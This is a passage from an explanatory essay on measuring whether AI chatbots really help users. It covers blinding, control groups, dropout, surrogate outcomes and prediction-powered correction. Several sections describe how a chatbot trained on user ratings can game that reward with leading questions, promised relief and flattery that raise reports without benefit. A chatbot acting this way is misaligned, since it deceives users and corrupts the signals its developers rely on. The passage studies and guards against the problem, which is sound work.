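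Participants' behaviour also suggested loyalty to the AI. At the end of the study, they could leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to it. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% stayed, and their odds of staying were twice those of people who had talked to it once. A developer who measured success by whether people wanted to continue would have chosen a friendly version, although its users' emotional health was no better. Their social health score didn't clearly improve either, as it should have if companionship had relieved loneliness. People may still value a companion for its own sake, even if these scores don't improve.

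A trial with more encouraging results shows how hard it is to distinguish benefit from loyalty and expectation. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 American students an app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Its chatbot asks students how they feel and suggests activities, many of which involve other people, such as complimenting someone. Students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six. They also reported less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging. Their negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

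The app may well have helped, since it encourages people to go back to their friends, which the model in the four-week trial wasn't designed to do. But students on the waiting list knew they had no app, and students who had it could guess what the researchers hoped to hear. Cachia and colleagues accept that they can't rule out an effect of this on the results. Two of them work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, everyone talked to an AI, so the groups had more similar reasons to expect improvement. Emotional health did not differ between people who used the friendly version and those who used the cold one.

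### Who is still there to answer

The longer a developer waits, the more people drop out. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. When they tried to survey the same people again about a year later, 439 (37%) responded. Most of the loss occurred because nearly 60% of the original group had left the website through which the researchers had recruited them. Roughly nine in ten of the rest took part again.

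The people who returned were still not typical, because they had reported lower well-being in the first survey and had used the chatbots less intensively. A developer who compared the average well-being of all 1,182 users with that of the 439 a year later would find a decline even if nobody's well-being had changed. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction, which estimates from the first survey how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. This correction can't fully account for anything the first survey didn't record, such as a crisis that began three months later.

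If 60% of the people who answer are better off but only 37% answer, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 85%. If 95% answer, as in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the range narrows to between 57% and 62%. Luettgau and colleagues got this response rate by waiting only two to three weeks and paying people at a higher rate to come back. Kirk and colleagues also paid their participants, and 91% of those who started their trial were still there at the end of the month. Ordinary chatbot users don't have this financial reason to stay.

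Random assignment doesn't solve the problem if the model affects who leaves. Suppose two versions each help 500 of their 1,000 users. Version A keeps all its users, but version B loses half of the people it fails to help. A month later, a survey of current users would show that A had helped 50% of them and B 67%. If B instead lost half of the people it had helped, because their problem was solved, its figure would be 33%. To compare the versions fairly, the developer has to follow up with everyone who started, including those who left.

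Of the 439 people who returned for Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and the researchers kept them in the analysis. Heavier users at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later. People who used it more at the second survey also spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The researchers did not assign people to use it more or less, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Either way, the developer would be unwise to count continued use after a year as a success.

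### Crediting one conversation for a distant outcome

Over the month, a participant in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had about 20 conversations and received perhaps a hundred or more replies, but had only one final score for emotional health. To train on that score, a developer has to decide how much each reply contributed to it. Most of the score has nothing to do with the replies, because events such as illness, promotions and holidays also affect emotional health.

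The simplest solution is to give every reply the same credit. If a user ends the month better off than expected, all the replies count as good, including the useless ones. If chance determined which replies people received, the useful ones would still come out ahead on average, since they would turn up a little more often among users who did well. But "a little" can mean a great many users. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups by the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about

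16 · (1 − r²) / d²

people in each group, where r is the correlation between the scores at the start and end. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, this correlation was about 0.89. Detecting a difference of 0.05, the advantage they found for a chatbot that knew about its user, would therefore take about 1,300 people per group. Now suppose that the 0.05 comes from 20 conversations that contribute equally. Each contributes 0.0025, and to detect the effect of one of them the developer would need 400 times as many people, or more than half a million per group. A single reply would need more still.

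A developer can reduce these numbers by pooling similar replies, for example by comparing all conversations in which the chatbot asked a question before giving advice with all those in which it didn't. But unless the developer randomized when it asked, the two groups of users will differ in other ways, as did the users who got the breathing exercise and those who got questions.

What users do between the conversation and the outcome makes it even harder to tell how much the chatbot helped. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who said they had followed the chatbot's advice about a problem had gained 0.11 more in well-being by the follow-up than those who hadn't, but the difference was 0.17 for advice about a hobby. People who act on suggestions may already have been ready to change something, and a reward model fitted to their outcomes would then reward the chatbot for improvement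 that came from their own motivation.

Delayed outcomes are easier to use for comparing whole versions of a model than for judging single replies. Each user talks to one version for the entire period, so the developer doesn't need to know which reply made the difference. Kirk and colleagues could therefore study friendliness with about 400 people on each version. But the comparison gives only one result per version after a month, while training on ratings uses millions of labels. A developer can use it to choose which of a few versions to release, but not to work out how the model should write its next reply. For more frequent guidance, the developer would need an early measure that predicts the later outcome, which a later section discusses.

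Models also change while the developer waits. Meta tested each new version of its characters for only seven days. If a test lasted three months, several newer versions could be ready before the first result arrived. As outside researchers, Zhang and colleagues didn't know whether Character.AI had changed its models or rules during the year between their surveys, so they couldn't tell which version of the chatbot their results applied to.

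## What does blinding add, and who can be blinded?

Students in the six-week Flourish study knew whether they had the app or were on the waiting list. Drug researchers avoid this problem by blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets the drug and who gets a placebo. A developer who compares two versions of a chatbot can blind some of the people involved, but what blinding can do is limited because users have to read what the chatbot writes.

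Blinding guards against two kinds of error. People who know which treatment they are getting may act differently, for instance by looking for extra help elsewhere. People who record results may record them more generously for the treatment they believe in. Researchers often call a trial "double-blind" if it guards against both. But Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, note that the term has no consistent meaning, so it is clearer to consider users, assessors and analysts separately.

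### Who can be blinded to what

A developer can easily hide which version of a model users are talking to by giving both versions the same name and interface. Users who have agreed to take part in tests also don't need to know what a particular test is about. But while a placebo pill in a drug trial looks just like the drug, the treatment in a chat is the text that users read. A user who reads "most people feel lighter after ten minutes of this" will expect to feel lighter, even without knowing that only one version writes such things.

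The person a developer most needs to blind depends on who supplies the outcome. Saltaji and colleagues' criteria require researchers to blind patients if patients report the outcome, and assessors if assessors measure it. A user who rates a conversation is both patient and assessor. An automatic record, such as a log of hours slept, requires blinding neither patients nor assessors.

Suppose a developer hires a psychologist to judge whether conversations helped. If the psychologist reads transcripts with the version names removed, they are blind in the usual sense. But they still read the chatbot's confident predictions and see the user type "yes, a bit" when the chatbot asks whether that feels better. If the chatbot argues persuasively that a colleague started a quarrel with the user, the psychologist has heard only the user's side and may be persuaded too. A language model that grades transcripts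 has the same problem, since its grade also depends on the chatbot's wording.

Suppose the psychologist phones the user two weeks later and asks about sleep, work and the quarrel, without having seen the conversation. Nothing the chatbot wrote can sway the psychologist directly. The user might still reveal which version they used by repeating its advice, so the psychologist should ask users not to mention the chatbot. The interview also depends on what the user says, and a user who believes the chatbot's promises may describe the two weeks too favourably. A fractions test marked by a stranger would avoid this problem, although a grateful student might still try harder on it.

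Analysts decide which conversations to exclude and which of several questions to treat as the main one. An engineer who has worked on version B for months may find more reasons to exclude its bad results. The developer can easily prevent this by calling the versions X and Y until those decisions are final. The people who design filters to remove bad labels from training data can be blinded in the same way. Few studies have measured how much blinding analysts helps. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) gathered 47 studies of blinding in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, but only one had usable data on statisticians, and its result was too uncertain to be informative.

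A doctor who learns which patients in a trial got the drug may treat those patients differently from the others. In a chatbot trial, the model takes the doctor's place, and its replies can change if its input reveals that a rating will follow. To avoid this, the developer should keep the input the same whether or not the interface will ask for a rating.

### When the treatment gives itself away

Psychedelic drugs are the standard example of a treatment for which blinding fails, because people usually notice within an hour or two whether they have taken one. In a 2023 trial of MDMA, a related drug, combined with therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, 94% of the patients who received MDMA and 75% of those who received the placebo guessed correctly which they had been given. The interviewers who scored symptoms from the patients' answers didn't know which treatment each patient had received,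 but most of the patients did. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore reflect hope among patients who felt the drug and disappointment among those who felt nothing.

Researchers measure this problem by asking participants to guess their group. A common index, calculated separately for each group, is

**blinding index = share who guess right − share who guess wrong.**

The blinding index for a group is 1 if everyone guesses correctly which version they had, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Suppose a developer tests a new version of a chatbot against the old one, and 70% of users in both groups say they had the new one, 20% say the old one and 10% don't know. The index is 0.5 for the new version and −0.5 for the old one. These users can't tell the versions apart and are hopeful that they had the new one. If instead 70% of each group guess right and 20% guess wrong,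 the index is 0.5 in both groups, and users can recognise the versions.

Users may guess correctly from how much better they feel, as patients may have done in the brain-stimulation trial for depression, so a correct guess doesn't always mean that the blinding failed. Asking for a guess early reduces this problem. Asking for the reason also helps, since "it used more emojis" suggests that the blinding failed, while "I feel better" may only reflect the improvement.

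Chatbots are easier to disguise than psychedelics if each participant uses only one version and so has nothing to compare it with. But regular users may notice at once that the chatbot has become warmer or slower since last week, even if its name hasn't changed.

### How much difference does blinding make?

Many studies of blinding divide the odds ratio from unblinded trials by the odds ratio from blinded trials. When the odds are of a bad outcome, a result below 1 means that unblinded trials make treatments look better. For example, if a blinded trial finds that a drug multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.5, and the result of the division is 0.85, an unblinded trial of the same drug would typically find about 0.43 (0.5 × 0.85).

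Pitre and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies, most of which compared blinded trials with separate, unblinded ones. MetaBLIND (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*) made the same kind of comparison in 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, and Saltaji and colleagues did so in 540 dental trials. Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, looked for trials that had randomly assigned patients to blinded and unblinded groups within each trial.

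| Study | Who was unblinded | Exaggeration of benefit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitre and colleagues | Patients | Factor of 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Assessors | Factor of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Patients who reported their own outcomes | Factor of 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Saltaji and colleagues | Patients | 0.12 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.23) |
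| Saltaji and colleagues | Assessors | 0.06 standard deviations (−0.06 to 0.18) |
| Saltaji and colleagues | Patients and assessors | 0.19 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.32) |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Patients who reported their own outcomes | 0.56 standard deviations (0.41 to 0.71) |

Moustgaard and colleagues found no evidence of an average difference. They suggested that blinding might matter less than people think, or that their method might have missed the effect, and they recommended that researchers keep blinding. Their result for patients who report their own outcomes doesn't contradict the others, because its interval runs from a large exaggeration to a large understatement and includes the 0.85 that Pitre and colleagues found for patients.

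The pooled results are not very reliable either. Pitre and colleagues judged nearly all the studies they used to be at high risk of bias, and rated the evidence on blinding patients as low certainty. For outcomes measured on a scale, their abstract and results section are inconsistent about whether leaving both patients and doctors unblinded exaggerates benefits.

*Investigating the impact of open label design on patient‐reported outcome results* (2020), a review of prostate cancer trials by Mouillet, Efficace and colleagues, checked whether patients' reports agreed with clinical outcomes such as survival. In trials where the new treatment did better clinically, patients also reported doing better in 16 of 19 blinded trials (84%) but only 15 of 36 unblinded ones (42%). Mouillet and colleagues found no significant effect of blinding in any of their comparisons, though a standard chi-square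 test on this one gives a p-value of about 0.01.

That gap is the opposite of what we would expect if unblinded patients exaggerated their improvement. But the trials also differed in other ways. Companies supported 81% of the blinded trials and 46% of the unblinded ones, and the blinded trials more often involved only advanced cancer. The review also recorded only which treatment patients' reports favoured, not by how much, so it would not have detected unblinded patients adding a fifth of a standard deviation to a benefit that was already clear.

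### Why the studies disagree

Comparing separate trials can mislead because a blinded trial and an unblinded one may also differ in their patients, doses and quality. Researchers may also take more trouble to blind a trial when they expect bias. The unblinded trials would then be those where blinding matters least, so the comparison would understate its effect. Mistakes about which trials were blinded also make the effect look smaller, as does counting trials as blinded when patients worked out what they were getting.

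Comparisons within a single trial avoid most of these problems, and Pitre and colleagues note that these comparisons tend to show larger effects. For ratings on a scale, one such study found that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by 0.2 standard deviations. But few such trials exist, and most of those that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found tested acupuncture, in patients who may have volunteered with unusually high hopes of it. The 0.56 also doesn't come only from inaccurate answers, since patients who know they are getting a treatment may really feel better for it.

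A lack of blinding can also bias results in either direction. In the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed, control patients were 1.79 times as likely to drop out if they were unblinded. They also seemed more likely to use other treatments, though that difference could be due to chance. If those treatments worked, they would have made the one on trial look less effective. An average bias near zero may therefore hide large biases that cancel out across trials.

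The effect of blinding probably depends most on how much people believe in the treatment and how much judgment the outcome requires. A patient's hopes can easily affect a rating of distress but hardly a record of death. In both respects, a chat about a quarrel is more like acupuncture than cancer surgery. A developer who can't blind users should therefore plan for a bias of several tenths of a standard deviation, not the average bias across all of medicine. That is as large as the effect of most chatbots. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 39 chatbot trials that estimated the benefit for depression and anxiety at about 0.3 standard deviations.

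### Giving the control group a conversation too

If researchers can't hide the treatment, they can use an active control, which is as believable as the treatment and involves as much attention but lacks the ingredient being tested. Many chatbot trials use a waiting list instead, including the best-known one, a 2025 trial of Therabot.

According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, the Therabot trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot, a chatbot, and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the first group received daily prompts to talk to the chatbot.

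Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Subtracting the waiting-list change, which would have come anyway, leaves 3.5 points. That difference combines any benefit of Therabot's advice with the effects of daily attention, hope and gratitude, and any disappointment among people who had to wait. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, gives the trial the top evidence rating, "Excellent". Randomisation is a strength of the trial, but it can't give both groups the same expectations when one has a chatbot and the other has nothing.

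A smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), used both kinds of control with 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 had structured sessions with ChatMind, an app based on a short form of talking therapy, and 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

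Depression scores on the same 27-point scale fell 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind than in the questionnaire group, and 0.44 more with ChatGPT. The similar results suggest that the structure of ChatMind's therapy added little. Without the ChatGPT group, the trial's designers might have credited that structure with the improvement. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale, so the improvement itself is uncertain.

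However, ChatGPT is not a placebo. It may have given good advice, in which case both chatbots helped, or both groups may have felt better merely because they had a chatbot and expected it to work. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, and it was too small to rule out a modest difference between the chatbots. Participants also knew which group they were in, although the instructions told the ChatGPT group to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot, which may have made the groups' expectations a little more alike.

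Choosing a control is hard. People expect little of a dull one, which makes the chatbot look too good. If the control contains something that works, the chatbot looks useless even when it helps. Birk and colleagues want controls to match the treatment in structure, in the attention people get, and in how credible and promising it seems. They describe trials in which the control group got popular online content of the kind people find when they search for help. Participants found it about as credible as purpose-built digital programmes and expected about as much from it. They also improved almost as much, with a difference of less than 0.15 standard deviations.

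A book seems to be a poor control for a chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.53 standard deviations more than books did, but by only 0.19 more than a waiting list. Taken literally, this would mean that reading the books was worse than waiting. With only five trials using books and three using waiting lists, differences in the chatbots and participants are a more likely explanation. Comparing the two controls reliably would require including both in the same trial.

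The evidence is weak overall. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of generative chatbots that covered 20 randomised trials, 14 of which had a high risk of bias. Depression improved by 0.21 standard deviations more in the chatbot groups than in the control groups, but a more cautious calculation gave an interval that included zero. Generative chatbots seemed more empathetic than rule-based ones, but people did not form a stronger working relationship with generative chatbots than with other conversational programs.

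Nobody has yet counted how often such trials use a suitable control. Druart, Faria and colleagues published a plan to do so in March 2026, *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*. They will search for health trials of language-model chatbots since January 2023 and record what each control group received, whether the researchers justified that choice, and whom they blinded. They will also check whether trials with weaker controls report success more often. They expect many controls to be poorly matched and poorly explained, but had published no results as of early December 2026.

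### The dispute over the MIT-OpenAI trial

A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers, with nearly 1,000 participants, shows how the choice of control can change the conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones, or conversations on any subject they chose. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but those who used the chatbot more each day tended to fare worse, for instance by socialising less.

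The researchers used the group with a free choice of subject as their baseline. Critics objected that people in this group could also talk about personal matters, so the baseline included some of the treatment. They argued that a waiting list would not have been suitable either, because it can't separate the effect of confiding in a chatbot from the effect of using one at all. They considered the impersonal group the best placebo. Compared with that group, people who had personal conversations reduced their socialising slightly more but seemed to do better on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

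The critics are right if the question is whether confiding in a chatbot does more good or harm than chatting to it about something else. But impersonal chats can also have effects, as the conversations about hobbies may have had in the UK trial. To find out whether using a chatbot makes people less lonely, the researchers would also have needed a group that didn't use one.

The better-known claim about heavy use doesn't depend on the placebo. Participants chose how long to talk, about five minutes a day on average, so the loneliest may have talked the most, as in the survey of Character.AI users.

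A developer training a chatbot can often avoid the dispute, because training only requires comparing two versions, and each can serve as the other's control. The versions already match in attention, interface and plausibility, except where their wording differs.

### What blinding can remove from a reward

Blinding users to the version removes their reactions to its name and to the announcement that it is new. Suppose a developer tests both the replies and the name, and users report these average falls in distress:

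| | Shown as the old model | Shown as the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's replies | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| New model's replies | 2.1 | 2.4 |

A developer who compares ratings before and after a public launch sees them rise from 2.0 to 2.4, but three-quarters of that increase comes from the new model's name. If users see the same name for both models, the difference shrinks to 0.1, the part due to the replies. Giving both models a neutral name does this without telling anyone anything false.

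Researchers can also use a false label to measure the effect of the label alone. *The synthetic self-hypothesis* proposes treating stuttering by showing people AI-altered videos in which they speak fluently. A "Sham AI" group would instead watch their own unaltered recordings, labelled "AI-processed". If both groups improved equally, the alterations would have added nothing. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, which is easier in a small trial than with millions of chatbot users.

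Hiding a new version's name doesn't hide its unfamiliar style. If it tells jokes and the old version never did, users may rate it highly because the jokes are a novelty. The friendly versions in the four-week UK trial lost much of their appeal as people got used to them, so a developer would have to keep testing until the novelty wore off.

Blinding also does not remove any expectation that a reply creates. In the earlier example, version B's prediction of relief and its leading question each added 0.3 points to the reported fall, so B scored 2.85 against 2.55 for version A, even though A's questions helped more. Users who don't know which version they are talking to will still report the same falls.

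The developer could remove this advantage by applying an active control to the replies, deleting the prediction and the closing question from version B. B's reported fall would then shrink to 2.25 points, and A would win. Adding the same two sentences to A would work equally well if they had the same effect there. But the developer has to know which sentences to match, and a policy can learn thousands of ways to sound hopeful during training.

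A blinded interviewer who phones two weeks later would probably avoid the effect of the leading question, but not the effect of the prediction if the user still believes it.

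## How could reports be checked before they are used as a reward?

A developer can't follow up with every user two weeks after a chat, so training will mostly have to rely on what users report at the time. Such a report is a surrogate outcome, an early measure used in place of a later one that matters more. Doctors often use surrogates, for instance judging a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Some surrogates have failed badly, so doctors have learned to check them before relying on them.

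### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they also prevent deaths. Its organisers admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned 1,498 of them to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, according to Journal Watch. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early.

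The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs made them less frequent, yet more patients died. Either the beats were a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, or the drugs did other harm that outweighed any benefit. A chatbot could fail similarly if it calmed users by assuring them that a colleague was to blame for a quarrel, and the quarrel then got worse.

A surrogate can also work for one treatment or group of people but not another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have wrongly applied the result of CAST to heart patients unlike those in the trial.

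### What a surrogate has to do

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates that researchers still use as a starting point. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that the surrogate must capture everything about the treatment that affects the later outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome.

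For a chatbot, this means that if two users start out equally distressed and report the same improvement, they should on average be equally well a month later, whichever version they used. A leading question can break this rule. Suppose two versions differ only in that one ends by asking "does that feel better?", which lowers users' distress ratings by 0.3 points without changing how they feel. Users of that version who report a fall of 2.5 points have improved only as much as users of the other version who report a fall of 2.2, so knowing which version they used helps predict how well they will be a month later.

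A correlation between reports and later outcomes across users isn't enough, because cheerful people may give good ratings and also be doing well a month later, whatever the chatbot wrote. For surrogates, which are measures used in place of the outcome in medical trials, Weir and Taylor distinguish the correlation across patients from the correlation across trials. The correlation across trials shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. They quote guidance for Britain's health service that the correlation across patients is not sufficient by itself.

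A developer would need the second kind of correlation, calculated across versions of the model instead of across trials. The two large British trials of chatbots provide two such comparisons, and neither is encouraging. Friendliness raised mood after each chat but not emotional health after a month, and talking about a problem lowered well-being only briefly. With many more comparisons, a developer could estimate the correlation and calculate what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that makes a later benefit likely. For example, a new version might have to reduce reported distress by half a point more than the old one before the developer should expect users to be better off later.

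### Predicting a late outcome from several early ones

One early measure will rarely capture everything that matters, so economists have developed a way to combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use one set of data to learn how early measures predict a late outcome, then apply the prediction to an experiment that has recorded only the early measures. The surrogate index is the expected late outcome Y, given the early measures S and what was known about the person beforehand, X:

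index = E[Y | S, X].

Suppose past data show that each point of reduced distress after a chat predicts 0.1 points of well-being a month later, and each extra hour of sleep that night predicts 0.3. If a new version lowers distress by 0.5 points more than the old one and adds 0.2 hours of sleep, its predicted advantage is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.11 points of well-being.

The prediction is correct under three assumptions:

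- Chance decides who gets which version, or the analysis accounts for whatever does.
- The early measures together meet Prentice's criterion, so the version has no effect on the outcome except through them.
- The early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the earlier data.

Athey and colleagues show that these assumptions can't be tested without late outcomes from the experiment. A developer therefore has to follow up with some users.

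They tested the index on a job-training programme in California, where researchers had tracked participants for nine years. They hid the late results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from records at three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came close to the programme's real effect on employment over nine years. Its estimate also had a 35% smaller standard error, because the index leaves out later events unrelated to the programme.

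*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the index on a company's revenue. After the first month, its estimates of an intervention's effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. But using revenue from the first one to six months directly to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

Wages and revenue are easier cases than well-being because early employment is part of the same record as later employment, while a user's rating of a chat is a different kind of measure from a repaired friendship. Hidden differences between people are also a problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that if something unmeasured affects both the early and late measures, the index can overestimate a treatment's effect, even if the whole effect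 passes through the early measures. For example, users with supportive friends may report more relief after a chat and also recover faster. The index would then count some of the friends' effect on recovery as an effect of the relief.

### How often do early results mislead online platforms?

Technology companies have the most experience with this problem, since large ones run thousands of experiments a year and most last only weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that a change that looks good early seldom turns out to be harmful later. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

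The exceptions often involve the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook once switched off several quality terms in its ranking formula, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's.

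Chatbots may be among the exceptions, because flattery, like clickbait, is attractive at first and may disappoint later. The general finding is also less reassuring than it sounds, because platforms compare early engagement with later engagement, and the two may agree even when users are no better off.

### Why training can break the prediction

Sigerson and colleagues describe a problem they call metric gaming. A platform might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. More people will be active on day 7, but their activity will no longer predict activity on day 60. Athey and colleagues give a similar example in which clicks predict sales when an advertisement is informative but not when it is clickbait.

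Training a chatbot on reports is in effect an automated search for such shortcuts. In the earlier example of picking the best of 16 replies, a fifth of the reported improvement was real, so an index fitted to those replies would correctly predict 0.2 points of benefit for each point of reported improvement.

Now suppose training makes the chatbot's tone more varied, so that the standard deviation of bias doubles from 2 points to 4, while that of benefit stays at 1. Picking the best of 16 then raises reports by 7.28 points instead of 3.95. A developer still using the old index sees the predicted benefit rise from 0.79 points to 1.46, while the actual benefit falls from 0.79 to 0.43.

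The prediction can also fail if the policy adds the same trick to every reply. If each chat ends with a leading question that lowers the distress rating by 0.3 points, the index predicts 0.06 points of benefit that nobody receives. A second early measure would help. With clickbait, for example, time spent on the seller's website helps show whether a click reflected real interest. Hours of sleep would probably be a better second measure than another rating, because the wording of a reply affects sleep less directly.

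### Correcting the prediction with a small sample

A developer who follows up with a random sample of users can measure how far the predictions are off and subtract the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to do this without assuming that the predictions are any good:

corrected average = average prediction − average of (prediction − outcome).

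The first average covers all the conversations, and the second only those in the follow-up sample. The 95% confidence interval is the corrected average plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_error/n + σ²_prediction/N),

where n is the number of users in the follow-up sample, N is the number of other conversations, and each σ is a standard deviation.

Suppose a model predicts that users in 100,000 conversations will gain an average of 0.40 points of well-being by the following month. The developer follows up with 1,000 randomly chosen users and finds that their outcomes are 0.25 points below the predictions on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The corrected gain is 0.40 − 0.25, or 0.15 points. The margin of error is 1.96 × 2/√1,000, or about 0.12, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.27. This calculation leaves out the sampling error in the average prediction, which is negligible with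 100,000 conversations.

The developer could instead ignore the predictions and average the 1,000 outcomes. If the outcomes had a standard deviation of 2.5, the developer would need about 1,560 follow-ups to get an equally narrow interval. Poor predictions can make the interval wider than it would be without them, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the method that gives predictions less weight when they are less informative.

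Some of these users would have felt better anyway, so the 0.15-point change does not measure the benefit of the conversation. To compare two versions, the developer can correct the average for each and subtract one from the other. With 1,000 follow-ups per version, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.18 points, which is too wide to detect most improvements between one version and the next. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take roughly 12,300 follow-ups per version.

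The developer has to test the predictions on different people from those used to fit the model. A model's errors are smaller on the cases it was fitted to, so reusing the same people would make the correction too small and the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. One solution is to divide the sample into parts and predict the outcomes in each part with a model fitted to the others.

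### If the people who reply are different

The calculation assumed that all 1,000 users replied. Suppose instead that the developer contacted 1,667 people to get those 1,000 replies, and that outcomes for the 667 who didn't reply were 0.75 points below prediction, perhaps because the people doing worst ignored the message. The average error for everyone contacted is then 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.45 points. The true change is 0.40 − 0.45, a loss of 0.05 points, but the developer still calculates a gain of 0.15 with an interval of 0.03 to 0.27. Contacting more people at the same response rate would narrow the interval but not correct the error.

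Song and colleagues found that no version of the method fixes this if the chance of a reply depends on the outcome itself. Averaging the replies without the predictions doesn't help either. If the chance of a reply depends only on things the developer knows, such as the starting rating, the developer can give more weight to replies from groups that seldom answer, as long as some people in every group reply.

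To find out which situation applies, a developer could choose 100 of the 667 people at random and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls or payment. The developer could trust the original estimate more if these people's outcomes were close to the prediction, but would have reason to distrust it if their outcomes were far worse than predicted.

### A procedure for checking reports

These methods can be combined with the precautions from earlier sections. Some of the steps below are established practice, and others are inferences that still need testing on a chatbot.

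| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Randomly assign users to versions | Standard practice in clinical trials and on online platforms |
| 2. Ask for a rating before the chatbot's first reply | Standard practice in clinical trials |
| 3. Ask for the second rating outside the conversation, in fixed words, with the first rating hidden | Inference from research on politeness and from FDA advice on questionnaires |
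| 4. Follow up with a random sample weeks later and correct the predictions | Angelopoulos and colleagues for the correction; its use on chatbot reports is an inference |
| 5. Follow up again and refit the prediction after each update of the policy | Inference from the finding of Sigerson and colleagues that surrogates go out of date |
| 6. Stop training on reports when they diverge from outcomes | Inference |

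The first three steps make the reports less biased, and the next two measure the remaining bias. In the third step, the question could come in a separate window or in a message an hour later.

The developer can also use the follow-up sample to find which of the policy's behaviors cause the prediction errors. If outcomes fall further below predictions in chats where the policy promised relief, the developer can lower the predictions for those chats. This comparison is most reliable if users were randomly assigned to receive a promise or not.

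A developer should set the stopping rule before seeing any results. In the worked example, the predicted gain of 0.40 lies outside the interval of 0.03 to 0.27, so the developer should stop using the prediction as a reward until it has been refitted. This mismatch doesn't mean the chatbot is harmful. The developer should withdraw a version only if its users fare worse than those of the previous version by more than chance would explain. With 95% intervals, about one check in 20 will raise a false alarm, so a developer who makes 40 checks a year should expect two.

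Chance differences between users can also mislead a developer who is testing whether reports predict outcomes across versions. If version A happens to get slightly more cheerful users than version B, they will report more improvement and also be doing better a month later, so early and late results will seem to agree even if the versions are identical. Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly splitting each experiment's users in two and taking the early result from one half and the late result from the other. They also warn that companies usually end experiments with bad early results, which leaves little evidence about whether a poor early result predicts a poor late one.

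### Systems that already train on later outcomes

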